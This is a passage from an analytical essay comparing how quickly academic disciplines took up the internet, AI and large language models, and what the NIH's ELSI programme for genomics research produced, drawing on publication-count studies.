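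*The State of Internet-Related Research in Communications, Marketing, and Advertising* (Cho and Khang, 2006) reports the highest share, with 537 internet papers among 4,050 in 15 journals from 1994 to 2003, or 13.3%. This is more than three times Tomasello's 4%, partly because it covers four more years, during which publication boomed. In Rice's communication data, 61% of the papers appeared from 2000 onwards. If Cho and Khang's papers followed the same pattern, and the journals published equal numbers of articles each year, internet papers made up about 9% of articles from 1994 to 1999 and 20% from 2000 to 2003. Timing would therefore explain around half of the gap. The rest probably comes from the choice of journals, since Cho and Khang included marketing and advertising, where online selling was an urgent subject.

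New journals also drew papers away from the older ones. *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* began in 1995 and *New Media & Society* a few years later, and neither was among Tomasello's five journals. When scholars can publish in a specialist journal, their discipline's total output on a subject may rise quickly while coverage in its leading journals hardly changes.

In *What Communication Scholars Write About*, Günther and Domahidi (2017) searched 15,172 articles from 19 communication journals, including both new journals, for the names of different media and related words. Some of the articles went back to the 1930s. Internet terms made up 1.2% of the mentions in 1985–1994, 19.3% in 1995–2004 and 34.3% in 2005–2014. Social media accounted for another 14.1% in the last period. In 1995–2004, television still appeared in more articles than the internet (437 against 264). The number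 of articles on television kept increasing afterwards, so the internet did not displace it. These figures probably overstate the discipline's interest slightly, because Günther and Domahidi mostly chose journals that ranked highly in 2014, which favours journals that had benefited from new media.

A discipline can look quick on one kind of measure and slow on the other. Biomedicine and communication reached their halfway marks within weeks of each other. Medline covered 4,600 journals, and if each published 100 articles a year, the roughly 3,200 internet papers from 2000 would have made up 0.7% of the total. Kim and Weaver's figure for communication in the same year is 7.5%, more than ten times as high. Far more biomedical researchers than communication scholars responded to the internet, but it remained a minor subject in their discipline.

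Rice's figures imply that the sociology database held more than 950 internet documents by the end of 2000, though these included dissertations and book reviews. Even so, DiMaggio, Hargittai and colleagues (2001) thought in *Social Implications of the Internet* that sociologists "need to study the Internet more actively". They particularly wanted sociologists to connect findings about individual users with the political and economic institutions that shaped what users could do. A keyword search could not have shown whether sociologists took this advice, because it counts a survey of email habits and a study of institutions equally.

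### The Association of Internet Researchers

As these papers accumulated, some of the people writing them began to organise. In an anniversary message to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers (2023), the communication scholar Steve Jones dated the idea for the association to 6 November 1998, near the end of a conference on the Web and cultural theory at Drake University in Iowa. The association launched informally the next year at a meeting of the International Communication Association in San Francisco, and held its first conference at the University of Kansas in September 2000.

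Nancy Baym, who helped found the association and organised that conference, described its early years in *Internet Research as is Isn’t, Is, Could Be, and Should Be* (2005). The founders were a small group of young scholars who felt out of place in their disciplines. Their mailing list had 14 subscribers in November 1998 and about 1,500 by 2005. They hoped 100 people would come to Kansas, and more than 200 came, from over 20 countries. Silver's report on the conference, *A Field Matures*, listed more than two dozen disciplines, including law, philosophy, public health and computer science.

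Silver also heard many participants describe how conferences, journals and their own departments had marginalised them. These accounts are useful because a count of published papers leaves out people who tried and failed to publish. But they do not show how common the experience was, because scholars who felt unwelcome in their own departments had the most reason to travel to Kansas for a new association.

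Economists and psychologists were almost absent from the association. Baym attributes this to the career benefits of joining, which were "murky at best". But one contributor to the journal issue she was introducing had listed 17 economics journals that routinely published internet research. Dating the response of economics by its presence in the association would therefore wrongly suggest that economists had ignored the internet.

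Frickel and Gross expect eminent scholars to lead new movements, because they are best placed to take the risk. The association only partly fits this pattern. Well-known professors such as the sociologists Manuel Castells and Barry Wellman gave keynote talks at the first conference, but graduate students and junior staff outnumbered senior academics among the members. Baym wrote that students often had to train their own teachers in the subject. This mix of members is closer to Kuhn's view that new approaches come from the young, although an association launched in 1999 is weak evidence about who wrote the first papers several years earlier.

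Internet researchers had a society, a conference and several journals, but few wanted their field to become a discipline. Baym introduced the journal issue on whether it already had, and her answer was a clear no. The field had no departments, few degrees and no shared theory or standards for judging work. Creating a department would take years of effort from people whose careers might not benefit. Several contributors also feared that firm boundaries would exclude good work, and members were already arguing over whether papers on mobile phones belonged at the conference. Others expected the internet to become a central subject within existing disciplines, much as Easterbrook had wanted lawyers to handle it within existing law.

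### Old theories and familiar methods

The largest survey of the next decade found that scholars had mostly studied the internet with the tools they already had. *Mapping the landscape of Internet Studies* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) analysed more than 27,000 articles from social science and humanities journals between 2000 and 2009. It grouped the articles by their keywords, without preset categories, and found four themes: health, business, society, and how people interact with technology. Over the decade, authors became more interested in how particular uses of the internet related to particular attitudes and behaviour.

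Peng and colleagues called the field "modestly theorized" and found that surveys, experiments and content analysis still dominated, although network methods were becoming popular. Health and business, two of the four themes, had large research communities long before the internet. This fits Kuhn's account that researchers welcome a new subject most readily when they can treat it as a version of a familiar puzzle.

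Earlier reviews of communication research had reached similar conclusions about theory. Only 17.1% of Kim and Weaver's items referred to a specific communication theory, and Lee and colleagues found an identifiable theory in 145 of their 1,277 papers, or 11.4%. The most common was "uses and gratifications", which explains people's choice of media by the needs they want to satisfy. Theories of how innovations spread came next, and both approaches were decades old.

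Communication scholars seldom used explicit theory on other subjects either. A summary from the Institute for PR, which promotes research on public relations, cites past studies that found explicit theory in 15% of internet articles and 8% of articles in general. It gives a figure of about 40% for later work on social media. Reviewers defined theory differently, and Lee and colleagues were strict, requiring explicit hypotheses or research questions. The percentages are therefore poor evidence that internet papers were less theoretical than the rest of the discipline.

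The internet prompted some new theory. *How Do Communication and Technology Researchers Study the Internet?* (Walther, Gay and Hancock, 2005) reviews a model that Walther proposed in 1996. It predicted that people who communicate only by text can become closer than people who meet in person, whereas earlier theories had mostly assumed that removing faces and voices would make communication colder. In this model, writers have time to present themselves well, readers fill the gaps with flattering guesses, and each then behaves in ways that confirm the other's good opinion. In one test, student groups on either side of the Atlantic worked together online for a semester, and members who saw photographs of one another reported less affection than those who never did. A count of papers, or even of theories per paper, gives this result the same weight as another survey of who had an email account.

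### Possible reasons for the delay

The simplest explanation for the timing is that there was little to study before the mid-1990s. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 million internet users worldwide in 1995, compared with 1.6 billion in 2009. Their data fit this explanation quite well. Papers on how people used and perceived new media appeared from 1991, but the category for effects on individuals and organisations was empty until 1997. It had two papers in 1997, two in 1998, and at least ten every year from 1999 to 2005. Effects take time to appear, and researchers then need time to measure them and publish.

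However, communication scholars and biomedical researchers had the same internet to study, so a shortage of users cannot explain why communication scholars gave it a several times larger share of their journal space. The internet was plainly a medium of communication, which gave communication scholars an advantage. Even so, a 1996 special issue of *Journal of Communication*, produced jointly with *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, opened with the question of why they should study it.

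Jankowski, Jones and colleagues (2004) give some direct evidence of resistance in *The internet and communication studies*. They describe how the London School of Economics expanded its programme in media and communications from 1997. A new director made room for such initiatives, often against "significant opposition from the more conservative social science departments". By 2002 the programme had about 120 students and 11 academic staff. The opponents may have objected to media studies in general, or to sharing money and posts, so the episode does not show that they were hostile to research on the internet.

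The publication counts fit all of these explanations. Journals' submission records would show how many scholars had tried and failed to publish research about the internet, but none of these researchers used them. Günther and Domahidi could not tell whether new journals had caused the growth in internet research or resulted from it, and suggested interviewing the editors. Interviewers could also ask how many internet papers the editors had rejected, though by 2017 the editors would have been recalling decisions from about twenty years earlier.

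## Publication counts for artificial intelligence and large language models

Researchers have worked on artificial intelligence since the 1950s, so every discipline could have taken it up long before chatbots existed. Castro-Torres and colleagues conducted the largest study of when each discipline did so, using about 227 million works published from 1960 to 2024. They mainly counted the adoption of AI as a research method. Others have counted any mention of AI or, more recently, of large language models (LLMs). Very few studies have directly measured which disciplines study AI as a subject, so the evidence on this is mostly indirect.

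### A language model as classifier

Castro-Torres and colleagues ran every abstract through a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The model first copied out the sentences that described the study's methods, then listed the methods in those sentences and labelled each one as AI or not. An essay on whether judges should use chatbots should therefore not count as adoption, because it contains no AI method.

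To check the results, five people labelled a sample of 911 abstracts, with three people reading each one. They agreed on which methods were AI only about 75% of the time, so the category is vague even to researchers. They settled their disagreements first among themselves and then by considering the model's answers. By these final labels, 85.8% of the works the model had classed as AI were AI, and it had found 97.9% of the AI works in the sample. Using the model's answers to settle the labels raised these figures slightly, from 83.0% and 96.2% under the labels that the people had agreed on their own.

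The paper also gives a 6.7% rate of missed AI works and a 0.88% rate of false alarms, and concludes that the trends are unlikely to overstate adoption. These two rates seem to be swapped. If the model found nearly all the AI works, but a seventh of the works it flagged were mistakes, then false alarms must outnumber misses.

The conclusion may still be right, because AI works are much rarer in the literature than in the sample, which deliberately included many of them. With the two error rates swapped, about 1.7% of the works labelled non-AI did use AI. In 2024, about 97% of social science and humanities works with a method were labelled non-AI, so at the same error rate the model would have missed AI in about 1.6% of works with a method. The published share is 2.8%, and about 0.4 percentage points of that would be works wrongly labelled as AI, so the true share would be around 4%. This correction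 is very rough because it depends on at most eight missed abstracts.

### When each domain adopted AI

The published shares for 2024 vary widely, both between the four domains and within them.

| Domain | Share using AI, 2024 | Highest field | Fields below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | Computer science, 23.5% | None |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | Neuroscience, 10% | Agricultural and biological sciences; ecology |
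| Health sciences | 3.8% | Cardiology, 5.4% | None |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | Business and management, 5.7% | Education; arts and humanities |

Ecologists reported using AI about as rarely as literary scholars did, and business scholars used it more than most medical researchers did. All the shares are percentages of works that report a research method, which excludes works such as philosophy articles that argue without data. AI's share of everything published in the humanities is therefore even lower.

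Castro-Torres and colleagues date the start of sustained growth in the physical sciences and engineering to the late 1980s. The other three domains have grown at a steady exponential rate since the 1990s, so they started perhaps ten years later. Growth then sped up in the physical sciences in about 2015 and in the other domains in around 2016. Castro-Torres and colleagues treat 2016 as the other domains' take-off, which suggests a lag of nearly thirty years, but this compares the start of growth in the physical sciences with a later acceleration in the other domains.

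The gap in the amount of AI work has lasted much longer. About 1% of works in the physical sciences and engineering used AI by the 1990s, a level that education and the arts and humanities had not reached by 2024. Growth rates are misleading here because they can be higher in fields that started with little AI work. The share in the arts and humanities grew twelvefold from 2005 to 2024, but it started below one work in 1,200. The share in control and systems engineering, which adopted AI early and ranks second only to computer science, grew 2.9-fold.

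### What abstracts leave out

Counts based on abstracts miss more AI use in some domains than in others. In the *PLOS One* articles that Castro-Torres and colleagues used as a check, reading the full text multiplied the count by 4.7 in the social sciences and humanities, 4.4 in the life sciences, 3.4 in the physical sciences and 3.0 in health. A sociologist who trains a program to sort newspaper articles will probably use the abstract to report what the newspapers said, and describe the program only in the methods section. An engineer's paper is more likely to be about the program itself.

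Counting from abstracts therefore exaggerates how far the social sciences and humanities are behind. The physical sciences' share in 2024 was 3.8 times theirs when counted from abstracts, but applying the *PLOS One* multipliers would reduce that to about 2.8 times. The multipliers are too high for the literature as a whole, because *PLOS One* mostly publishes quantitative studies, and Castro-Torres and colleagues did not check how often their full-text search returned false positives.

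They had expected abstracts to mention AI less as it became routine, just as few authors now name the software they use to run a regression. They suggest that mentions instead grew faster in abstracts than in full texts because authors had settled on standard ways to describe AI methods, which made the methods easier to detect.

### Using AI and discussing it

Castro-Torres and colleagues also counted works that used any of 60 AI terms, whether or not the works adopted AI. Subtracting the works that adopted AI leaves a rough measure of works that develop or discuss it. In the social sciences and humanities, more works mentioned AI than adopted it throughout the period, probably because scholars there comment on AI as well as use it. The two counts were about equal until 2002 in the life sciences and until 2014 in the health sciences.

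This gap is the closest their data come to showing recognition. It suggests that biologists and medical researchers used AI for years before they discussed it much, as Kuhn's account would predict. But the word list and the language model make different mistakes, which may explain part of any gap between the two counts. In engineering, the extra papers may mostly describe new AI techniques.

Adopting AI also seems to bring researchers into contact with computer science. Almost 75% of the works that used AI cited at least one computer science paper, compared with fewer than 30% of other works. This may not be the contact that matters in the epidemic model, since a biologist can cite the paper that introduced an image classifier without reading anything about safety.

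### Growth and spread from 1985 to 2022

In an earlier study, *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) counted every kind of engagement with AI together. They searched the abstracts of about 77 million English-language papers in 20 fields for AI terms. To build the list of terms, they started with a few obvious phrases, used a program to find words that appear in similar contexts, and asked AI researchers to remove misleading ones. By 2022, nearly 9% of the papers mentioned AI. They report growth of 1,293% since 1985, which they call thirteenfold, though it is closer to fourteenfold. Nearly all of this growth came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

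The sample leaves out law, sociology and geography because the database covered them unevenly from year to year. The finding that engagement grew in every field therefore does not extend to these three, though law and sociology are two of the disciplines best placed to study how AI affects institutions.

Duede and colleagues then asked whether AI papers were spreading across each field's journals or collecting in a few specialist ones. They used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from studies of income. For a field with *n* journals, they listed the percentage of AI papers in each journal, *x*, from lowest to highest, and calculated:

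G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n Σxᵢ)

Here *i* is the journal's place in the list. They called 1 − G "ubiquity". Suppose a field has four journals, and AI papers appear at first in only one of them:

| | Journal A | Journal B | Journal C | Journal D | G | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Later year | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For the later year, the formula multiplies the four percentages by −3, −1, 1 and 3, which gives −6, −4, 6 and 24. Their total is 20, and dividing it by 80, which is four times the sum of the percentages, gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Doubling every journal's percentage would leave the result unchanged, so ubiquity measures how evenly AI papers are spread, not how many there are.

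Ubiquity rose in every field, most rapidly in the last decade of the data. Some of that rise would have happened anyway as AI papers became more common. If 1% of a field's papers concern AI and they are spread randomly among journals that each publish 50 papers a year, about 60% of the journals will have none in a given year. At 5%, only about 8% will have none. The average score over all fields and years was 0.15, so AI papers were heavily concentrated for most of the period.

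The title *Oil & Water?* refers to the papers' subject matter. Duede and colleagues represented each paper's title and abstract as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and compared the yearly averages for different groups. Between 1985 and the early 2020s, AI papers in 14 of the 19 fields other than computer science became more like computer science's AI papers. In 16 of all 20 fields, AI papers also became less like the rest of their field's work. The drift was greatest in environmental science, materials science and geology.

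The four exceptions were art, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. Philosophers' AI papers moved furthest from computer science and closest to the rest of their own discipline. Duede and colleagues had reasoned in advance that this would happen if scholars asked their own discipline's questions about AI instead of borrowing computer science's. The pattern in philosophy therefore looks more like recognition, while the pattern in chemistry, where similarity to computer science rose by 43%, looks more like adoption. However, probably few philosophy papers from 1985 contained the search terms, so philosophy's starting point may be unreliable.

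Duede and colleagues also found that AI spread furthest across journals when AI papers and a field's other papers were becoming less alike. This result is weaker, because their statistical model accounted for only about 12% of the variation. The model also adjusted for lasting differences between fields but not for changes that affected all fields in the same year, so two unrelated trends over the same decades could produce the same association.

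### An earlier wave of interest

*Oil & Water?* searched for terms from current AI, which is based on neural networks. Duede and colleagues deliberately left out the vocabulary of older systems, which followed hand-written rules. A 1985 paper on "expert systems", which apply rules supplied by specialists, might not have counted. The real growth in AI research was therefore probably less than thirteenfold.

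*A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) used a wider vocabulary of 594 terms, taken from more than 20 online glossaries. It found about 1.09 million papers from 1970 to 2017. Of these, 48% came from outside computer science, mathematics and statistics, the disciplines to which AI is usually assigned.

They measured each discipline's distance from the nearest of the three home disciplines by how often papers cited the two together. They then averaged the squared distance over each year's AI papers, so the result rose when distant disciplines took part. AI research was widely spread before 1988, with contributions from philosophy, psychology and engineering. It then contracted into the home disciplines until 2010, when it began to spread again, about ten years after the number of AI papers had begun to climb.

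Some disciplines that look late to AI took it up early and then left. Gargiulo and colleagues found that several social sciences fell in the rankings after the 1990s because they had worked mainly with expert systems and other older kinds of AI. A sociologist who wrote about expert systems in 1987 had little reason to follow the field into neural networks. For such a discipline, the delay before it took up newer kinds of AI is more informative than the year of its first paper.

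Gargiulo and colleagues also compared the number of AI papers in each discipline with the number expected for its size. Only the arts and humanities consistently had fewer than expected. Physics had less AI than management, geography or linguistics did.

They also found that authors who published only in the home disciplines seldom wrote papers with authors who never published there. A fairly small group in fields such as engineering and mathematical biology connected the two. Such rare contact could cause long delays in the epidemic model. But AI techniques still reached medicine and biology, so many researchers must have learned them by reading, from software or through intermediaries.

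### Counting papers on large language models

The emergence of LLMs is easier to date than that of AI in general, although their names complicate searches. Li, Dinh and colleagues (2024), in *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall*, searched OpenAlex for general terms and model names, starting from October 2018, when Google released an early language model called BERT. They collected 177,462 papers and kept 59,293 after removing duplicates and using a language model to discard irrelevant results. They also excluded editorials and opinion pieces, which may have removed some of the first responses from disciplines that tend to publish arguments before data.

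Li and colleagues mainly studied whether LLMs brought people from different departments together. They measured the variety of departments among a paper's authors using Shannon entropy, which is zero if five authors share a department and 1.52 if two come from one department, two from another and one from a third. After the release of ChatGPT, this variety increased significantly more in computer science and social science than among comparison papers. So social scientists working on LLMs increasingly wrote with people from other departments, at a time when AI developers and outside disciplines had seldom collaborated.

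*Rise of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Science* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2025) provides the best evidence on the mix of disciplines. It compares papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, with other AI papers from 2017 to 2023. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a review of AI in science, summarises the results as showing that growth since 2022 was especially strong in the social sciences, psychology, education and the arts, where AI's effects on society had become a major subject of research.

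Education and the arts had some of the lowest adoption rates in Castro-Torres and colleagues' data. If both results are right, scholars in these disciplines were writing about generative AI but rarely reporting it as a research method, so counting adoption would badly understate their interest. Education had reason to respond quickly, because students began handing in essays written by chatbots within weeks of ChatGPT's release. But Ding and colleagues' data end in 2023, when most of these papers were new, and a burst of articles on cheating may not lead to lasting research.

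The response came later in the natural sciences. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers using AI at first kept growing on its existing trend after ChatGPT appeared, then grew faster across disciplines. They attribute the delay partly to peer review. Citing Stanford University's AI Index, Jedlička reports that natural scientists published about 80,000 AI papers in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024.

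### Words that reveal AI-assisted writing

Researchers can also look for signs of LLM use in papers on other subjects. Chatbots overuse certain words, so a sudden rise in those words suggests that authors are writing with LLMs. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, tracked vocabulary in 14 million biomedical abstracts and estimated that authors had used LLMs on at least 10% of those from 2024. These counts measure the use of LLMs in writing, so they can include papers that add nothing to medicine's research on AI, such as a kidney disease study with an abstract written by a chatbot.

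Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 words associated with LLMs across six databases in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers containing "delve" or its variants rose by about 3,700% in materials science, but by less than 500% in the arts and humanities, the social sciences and psychology. They concluded that LLM use was strongest in science and engineering.

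That ranking depends heavily on how common the words were beforehand. Humanities scholars already used "delve" fairly often, while mathematicians almost never did. In mathematics, the share rose more than 30-fold, from 0.02% to 0.72%, but this was a gain of only 0.7 percentage points. In the arts and humanities it reached 1.67%. If it had started at 0.3%, it would have grown less than sixfold but gained about 1.4 points, twice as much as in mathematics.

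A follow-up by Thelwall and Kousha (2026), *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, measured increases in percentage points and found a different order of fields. It searched 1.25 million full texts from the publisher MDPI for 80 terms. From 2021 to 2025, journals in social science, environmental science and electronic engineering had some of the largest increases, and life science journals had smaller ones. The terms became 12 percentage points more common on average in *Journal of Risk and Financial Management*, 10 in *Education*, 5 in *Religions* and 2 in *Universe*, a physics journal. The follow-up also used different journals and more terms than the earlier study, so the change of measure may not explain the whole reversal.

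These words are becoming a less reliable sign of LLM use. "Underscores" appeared in 0.8% of the MDPI articles in 2021 and 22.8% in 2025, but 30 of the 80 terms, including "delve", became rarer between 2024 and 2025. This decline doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people were using LLMs, because authors may have learned to delete the best-known signs, or newer models may use them less.

### AI in the leading journals

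The most direct test of recognition would be to count the articles about AI in a discipline's leading journals. No established count of this kind appears to exist for economics, political science or sociology. The figures most often available for individual disciplines concern AI as a tool.

*AI and the research assistant* (2026) covers working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a leading American outlet for new economics research. None from late 2022 disclosed AI use, compared with 13.8% from early 2026. Elsewhere, disclosure is a poor guide to actual use. Price (2026), in *Academic journals AI policies fail to curb the surge*, reports a study in which only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023, about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. The rise in economics may therefore reflect a greater willingness to disclose AI use as well as greater use.

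According to Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026), Julian Nyarko ran an AI-text detector on 273 articles that top law reviews published in 2025 and found signs of AI writing in nine, or 3.3%. The test detects AI-written text, so it doesn't measure how many of the articles are about AI.

Sociologists have separated the different meanings of uptake. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Sociological Research*, surveyed 433 authors from 50 sociology journals about AI as a research tool. *Bridging AI and sociology*, by Zeng and Fan, compares China and the United States using seminars at ten top departments, staff profiles and national conferences. According to the University of Oxford's *National context shapes AI's transformation of sociology*, they distinguish AI as a resource for sociologists, as a force changing society that sociologists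 should study, and as a topic through which departments present themselves to the public. American sociologists took up AI earlier, while Chinese use has accelerated since 2023. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, also separates studying AI from using it as a tool, and adds that AI should prompt social scientists to return to their theories of technology and social order.

Zeng and Fan's third category is a reason to be cautious about seminar counts, because a department can hold a well-publicised event on AI without anyone in it publishing on the subject.

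Some journal-level counts exist elsewhere. Shang, Ma and Moulaison-Sandy (2025), in *How does digital humanities research talk about AI?*, analysed 2,488 abstracts from three leading digital humanities journals. Digital humanists already use computers to study texts and images, so their response is a poor guide to how historians or literary critics in general respond. Jedlička found about 50 papers containing the words "artificial intelligence" in *Nature* in 2015 and more than 700 in 2025. These counts cover all the sciences and combine papers that use AI with papers that study it.

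Better counts would take little time. Castro-Torres and colleagues allowed their coders about 40 seconds for each abstract. At that pace, one person could sort the abstracts of all 273 of Nyarko's law articles in about three hours, marking which study AI, which only use it and which do neither. Repeating this for each year since 2015 would show when leading law reviews began to treat AI as a legal subject.

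### Comparing LLMs with the internet

According to *The use of generative artificial intelligence in research* (2025), mentions of AI chatbots in scientific literature rose 13-fold between November 2022 and December 2023. Duede and colleagues found a similar increase for AI as a whole, but over 37 years. A growth multiple depends on the starting number, so these figures don't show that academics responded much faster to LLMs than they had to the internet. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, when there were very few AI chatbots to mention. Rice's search found no communication papers on the internet by the end of 1993, so the internet's growth multiple from that year would be infinite.

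The measured speed of response again depends on the starting date. The response to LLMs takes four years longer when counted from BERT, Li and colleagues' starting point, than from the release of ChatGPT. The response to the internet also looks quick when counted from the public release of the Web's software, since library science passed Rice's 5% mark only a year later.

Rice's marks can't yet resolve the question, because the halfway year for LLMs will keep moving later as long as work on them grows. Changes in publishing would also distort the comparison. Kousha and Thelwall point out that OpenAlex often dates a paper by its first appearance, usually as a preprint, so its dates can be about a year earlier than those in other databases. Most internet research in the 1990s had no preprint, so it is dated by when a journal published it, which includes the delay before publication.

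A fairer comparison would use the share of a discipline's journal articles that concerned each technology the same number of years after it became available to the public. In communication research, the internet accounted for 2.3% of articles in 1996, three years after the release of the Web, if Kim and Weaver's percentages are shares of everything the journals published. Completing the comparison would require the share of articles in similar journals that concerned LLMs in 2025. That count would have to include papers that use the terms "ChatGPT" or "generative AI", and exclude those that only used a chatbot to classify data.

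Until someone produces such figures, the case for a faster response is strong only for the use of LLMs as writing tools. Kobak and colleagues' estimate implies that researchers had used LLMs on at least a tenth of biomedical abstracts by the second year after ChatGPT's release. Mentions of LLMs probably also spread faster than mentions of the internet did, given how many fields began mentioning LLMs within a year or two. It remains unknown whether lawyers, sociologists or political scientists were any quicker to make LLMs a subject of their own research.

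## Genomics and nanotechnology: what paid programmes of social research produced

Scholars outside computer science took up the internet and AI largely on their own initiative. With human genetics and nanotechnology, governments tried to speed up the process by paying lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study each technology before most of its effects had appeared. If funding shortens the recognition lag, the effect should be visible in these two cases. The evidence is limited because it compares the years before and after the funding, with no unfunded group for comparison, and much of it comes from people the programmes paid.

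### How the genome programme began

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, mapped and sequenced human DNA. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was the first head of the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. At a press conference in October 1988, he announced that part of the budget would pay for studies of the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The resulting programme became known as ELSI.

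Juengst (1996), the programme's first chief, recalled in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that Watson made the decision to fund social research on his own, in reply to a reporter's question. Congress was as surprised as the scientists were, though people often assume that it imposed the idea. It wrote the arrangement into law only in 1993, when it required NIH to spend at least 5% of its genome budget on such research.

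Funders usually pay for research that scholars already want to do, so any growth afterwards might have happened without the funding. Watson's announcement did not follow a surge of scholarly interest, which makes ELSI a somewhat better test of whether funding increases research, although the subject was not new. *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program* (Hanna, 1995) lists a report on genetic screening from the National Academy of Sciences in 1975 and reports on screening and gene therapy from a presidential commission in the early 1980s. By 1989 there were 17 reports on gene therapy, and one expert told a congressional advisory committee that there was little need for another.

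Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) nevertheless say in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that almost no literature on the social impact of new technologies existed before ELSI, apart from narrow technology assessments and some sociology. Both accounts can be true if most of the early thinking took place in official committees and little in university departments.

NIH spent $1.57 million on ELSI in the 1990 financial year and about $22 million in 2020. The Department of Energy, its partner in the genome project, set up a smaller programme after Senator Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the two agencies had spent about $76 million. Although that is a small sum in genetics, it is very large in philosophy or law, and *Adapt or perish?* notes that the spending suddenly made NIH the world's largest public funder of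 bioethics research.

Other governments adopted similar arrangements, many of which Dolan and colleagues list. The shares were always small:

| Programme | Share for social and ethical research |
|---|---|
| US genome research, NIH | 3% at first, 5% from 1991, 5.3% in 2021 |
| US genome research, Department of Energy | 3%, until the first human sequence was complete |
| Dutch genomics programme, 2001 | 4% of €189 million |
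| Recent Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes | 2–5% |
| US nanotechnology programme, 2009 | 2.7% |

### Who received the grants

NIH's first ELSI grants went to researchers who had recognised the technology before NIH offered them money. According to Hanna, nearly $900,000 went to eight researchers, all white men and all specialists in genetics and ethics who had already published widely on the topics they proposed to study.

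The range of topics soon widened. Hanna lists 12 representative grants from the programme's early years, worth $4.4 million in total. About half of the money went to the three largest, on the spread of genetic tests, screening for cystic fibrosis, and insurance. Smaller grants covered theology, women and the genome project, and heredity in American popular culture. Boyer and McEwen, who directed the programme from the 1990s, say in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that legal scholars and bioethicists dominated these years. Many of them wrote about possible genetic discrimination by employers and insurers.

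By 2000 the balance had changed. An official review that year found very few legal, philosophical, theological, sociological or economic analyses among the funded projects, Dolan and colleagues report. The reviewers thought the reason might be NIH's standard research grant, the R01, which suits medical researchers collecting data better than philosophers developing arguments. The programme's priorities probably contributed too. Boyer and McEwen write that research on bringing genetics into medical practice took up a substantial part of the budget, and Dolan and colleagues suggest that work with no clinical use may have received lower priority.

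A presentation on the website of the National Nanotechnology Initiative lists ten fields that the NIH programme funded, including philosophy, anthropology, religion and public policy, but not economics. Money intended for scholars in general therefore reached disciplines whose work resembled medical research much more than it reached others.

The programme was also slow to respond to patenting, one of the most important consequences of the genome project. Patents were on its original list of research topics, yet Hanna found only one early grant on commercial interests in genetics, for $100,000 in 1992. By then Watson had clashed with the director of NIH over patenting DNA sequences, and the dispute contributed to Watson's resignation. Boyer and McEwen acknowledge that the programme had little influence on patent policy until after 2004, when it began funding larger research centres and found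 a team with the necessary legal, scientific and economic knowledge. Grant holders also could not easily ask whether the genome project deserved its budget. Juengst accepted this limit because the programme took the value of genome research for granted.

### A literature and a career path

ELSI scholars have produced thousands of articles, books and other works, according to Dolan and colleagues, but no count of the whole literature by year and discipline appears to exist. *Mapping ethical, legal, and social implications (ELSI) of preimplantation genetic testing (PGT)* covers one topic, the testing of embryos for genetic conditions before implantation, and found 506 publications worldwide between 1999 and 2019. Fewer than ten appeared each year at the start, 20 to 30 a year from 2005 to 2017, and 49 in 2019. Output grew at least fivefold in two decades, while a literature growing at the same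 rate as Scopus would have grown about 2.6-fold. But interest in embryo testing might have grown this much without ELSI, and many of the authors worked in countries with other funders.

The programme's effect on careers is clearer. From 2004 it funded centres of excellence at universities, initially four full and three exploratory, with training as a main purpose. In 2020 it spent about $4 million, 18% of its budget, on training, including three programmes for doctoral students and recent graduates. A student could therefore train in ELSI research, take a post at a centre and then apply to the programme for grants. Even so, *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* described ELSI, 25 years after it began, as only "starting to emerge as a field in its own right".

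Some of the growth probably came at the expense of other subjects. When asked whether the genome project would distort research in molecular biology, the geneticist Eric Lander replied that it was much more likely to distort research in bioethics. Juengst agreed that this could happen but did not think it was a problem for genome scientists. A bioethicist who gives up a study of hospital care to write about genetic tests helps the field recognise genetics sooner, but hospital care is then studied less.

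Economists and sociologists also took up genetics as a research method, which is adoption rather than recognition. An international group of social scientists formed the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium in 2011 to search for genetic differences associated with behaviour. In a study of more than 126,000 people, published in *Science* in 2013, Rietveld and colleagues found three genetic variants associated with years of schooling. A score based on all the measured variants accounted for only about 2% of the differences in schooling. This research became possible when DNA tests became cheap enough to use on very large samples, about twenty years after ELSI began.

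### Whether ELSI changed science or policy

The most common complaint about ELSI has been that it produced articles but changed little else. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* cites a 1996 commentary by Marshall in *Science* that reported doubts about the programme's "blurry mandate" and its distance from the uses of genetic science. Watson gave an unflattering defence of the programme, saying, "It kept us from being attacked."

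Hanna thought the design was at fault. NIH had told a seven-person working group to develop policy, but gave it no authority and no clear way to pass its findings to policymakers. A House of Representatives committee reached a similar conclusion in 1992. The grant holders published in academic journals, which few legislators read.

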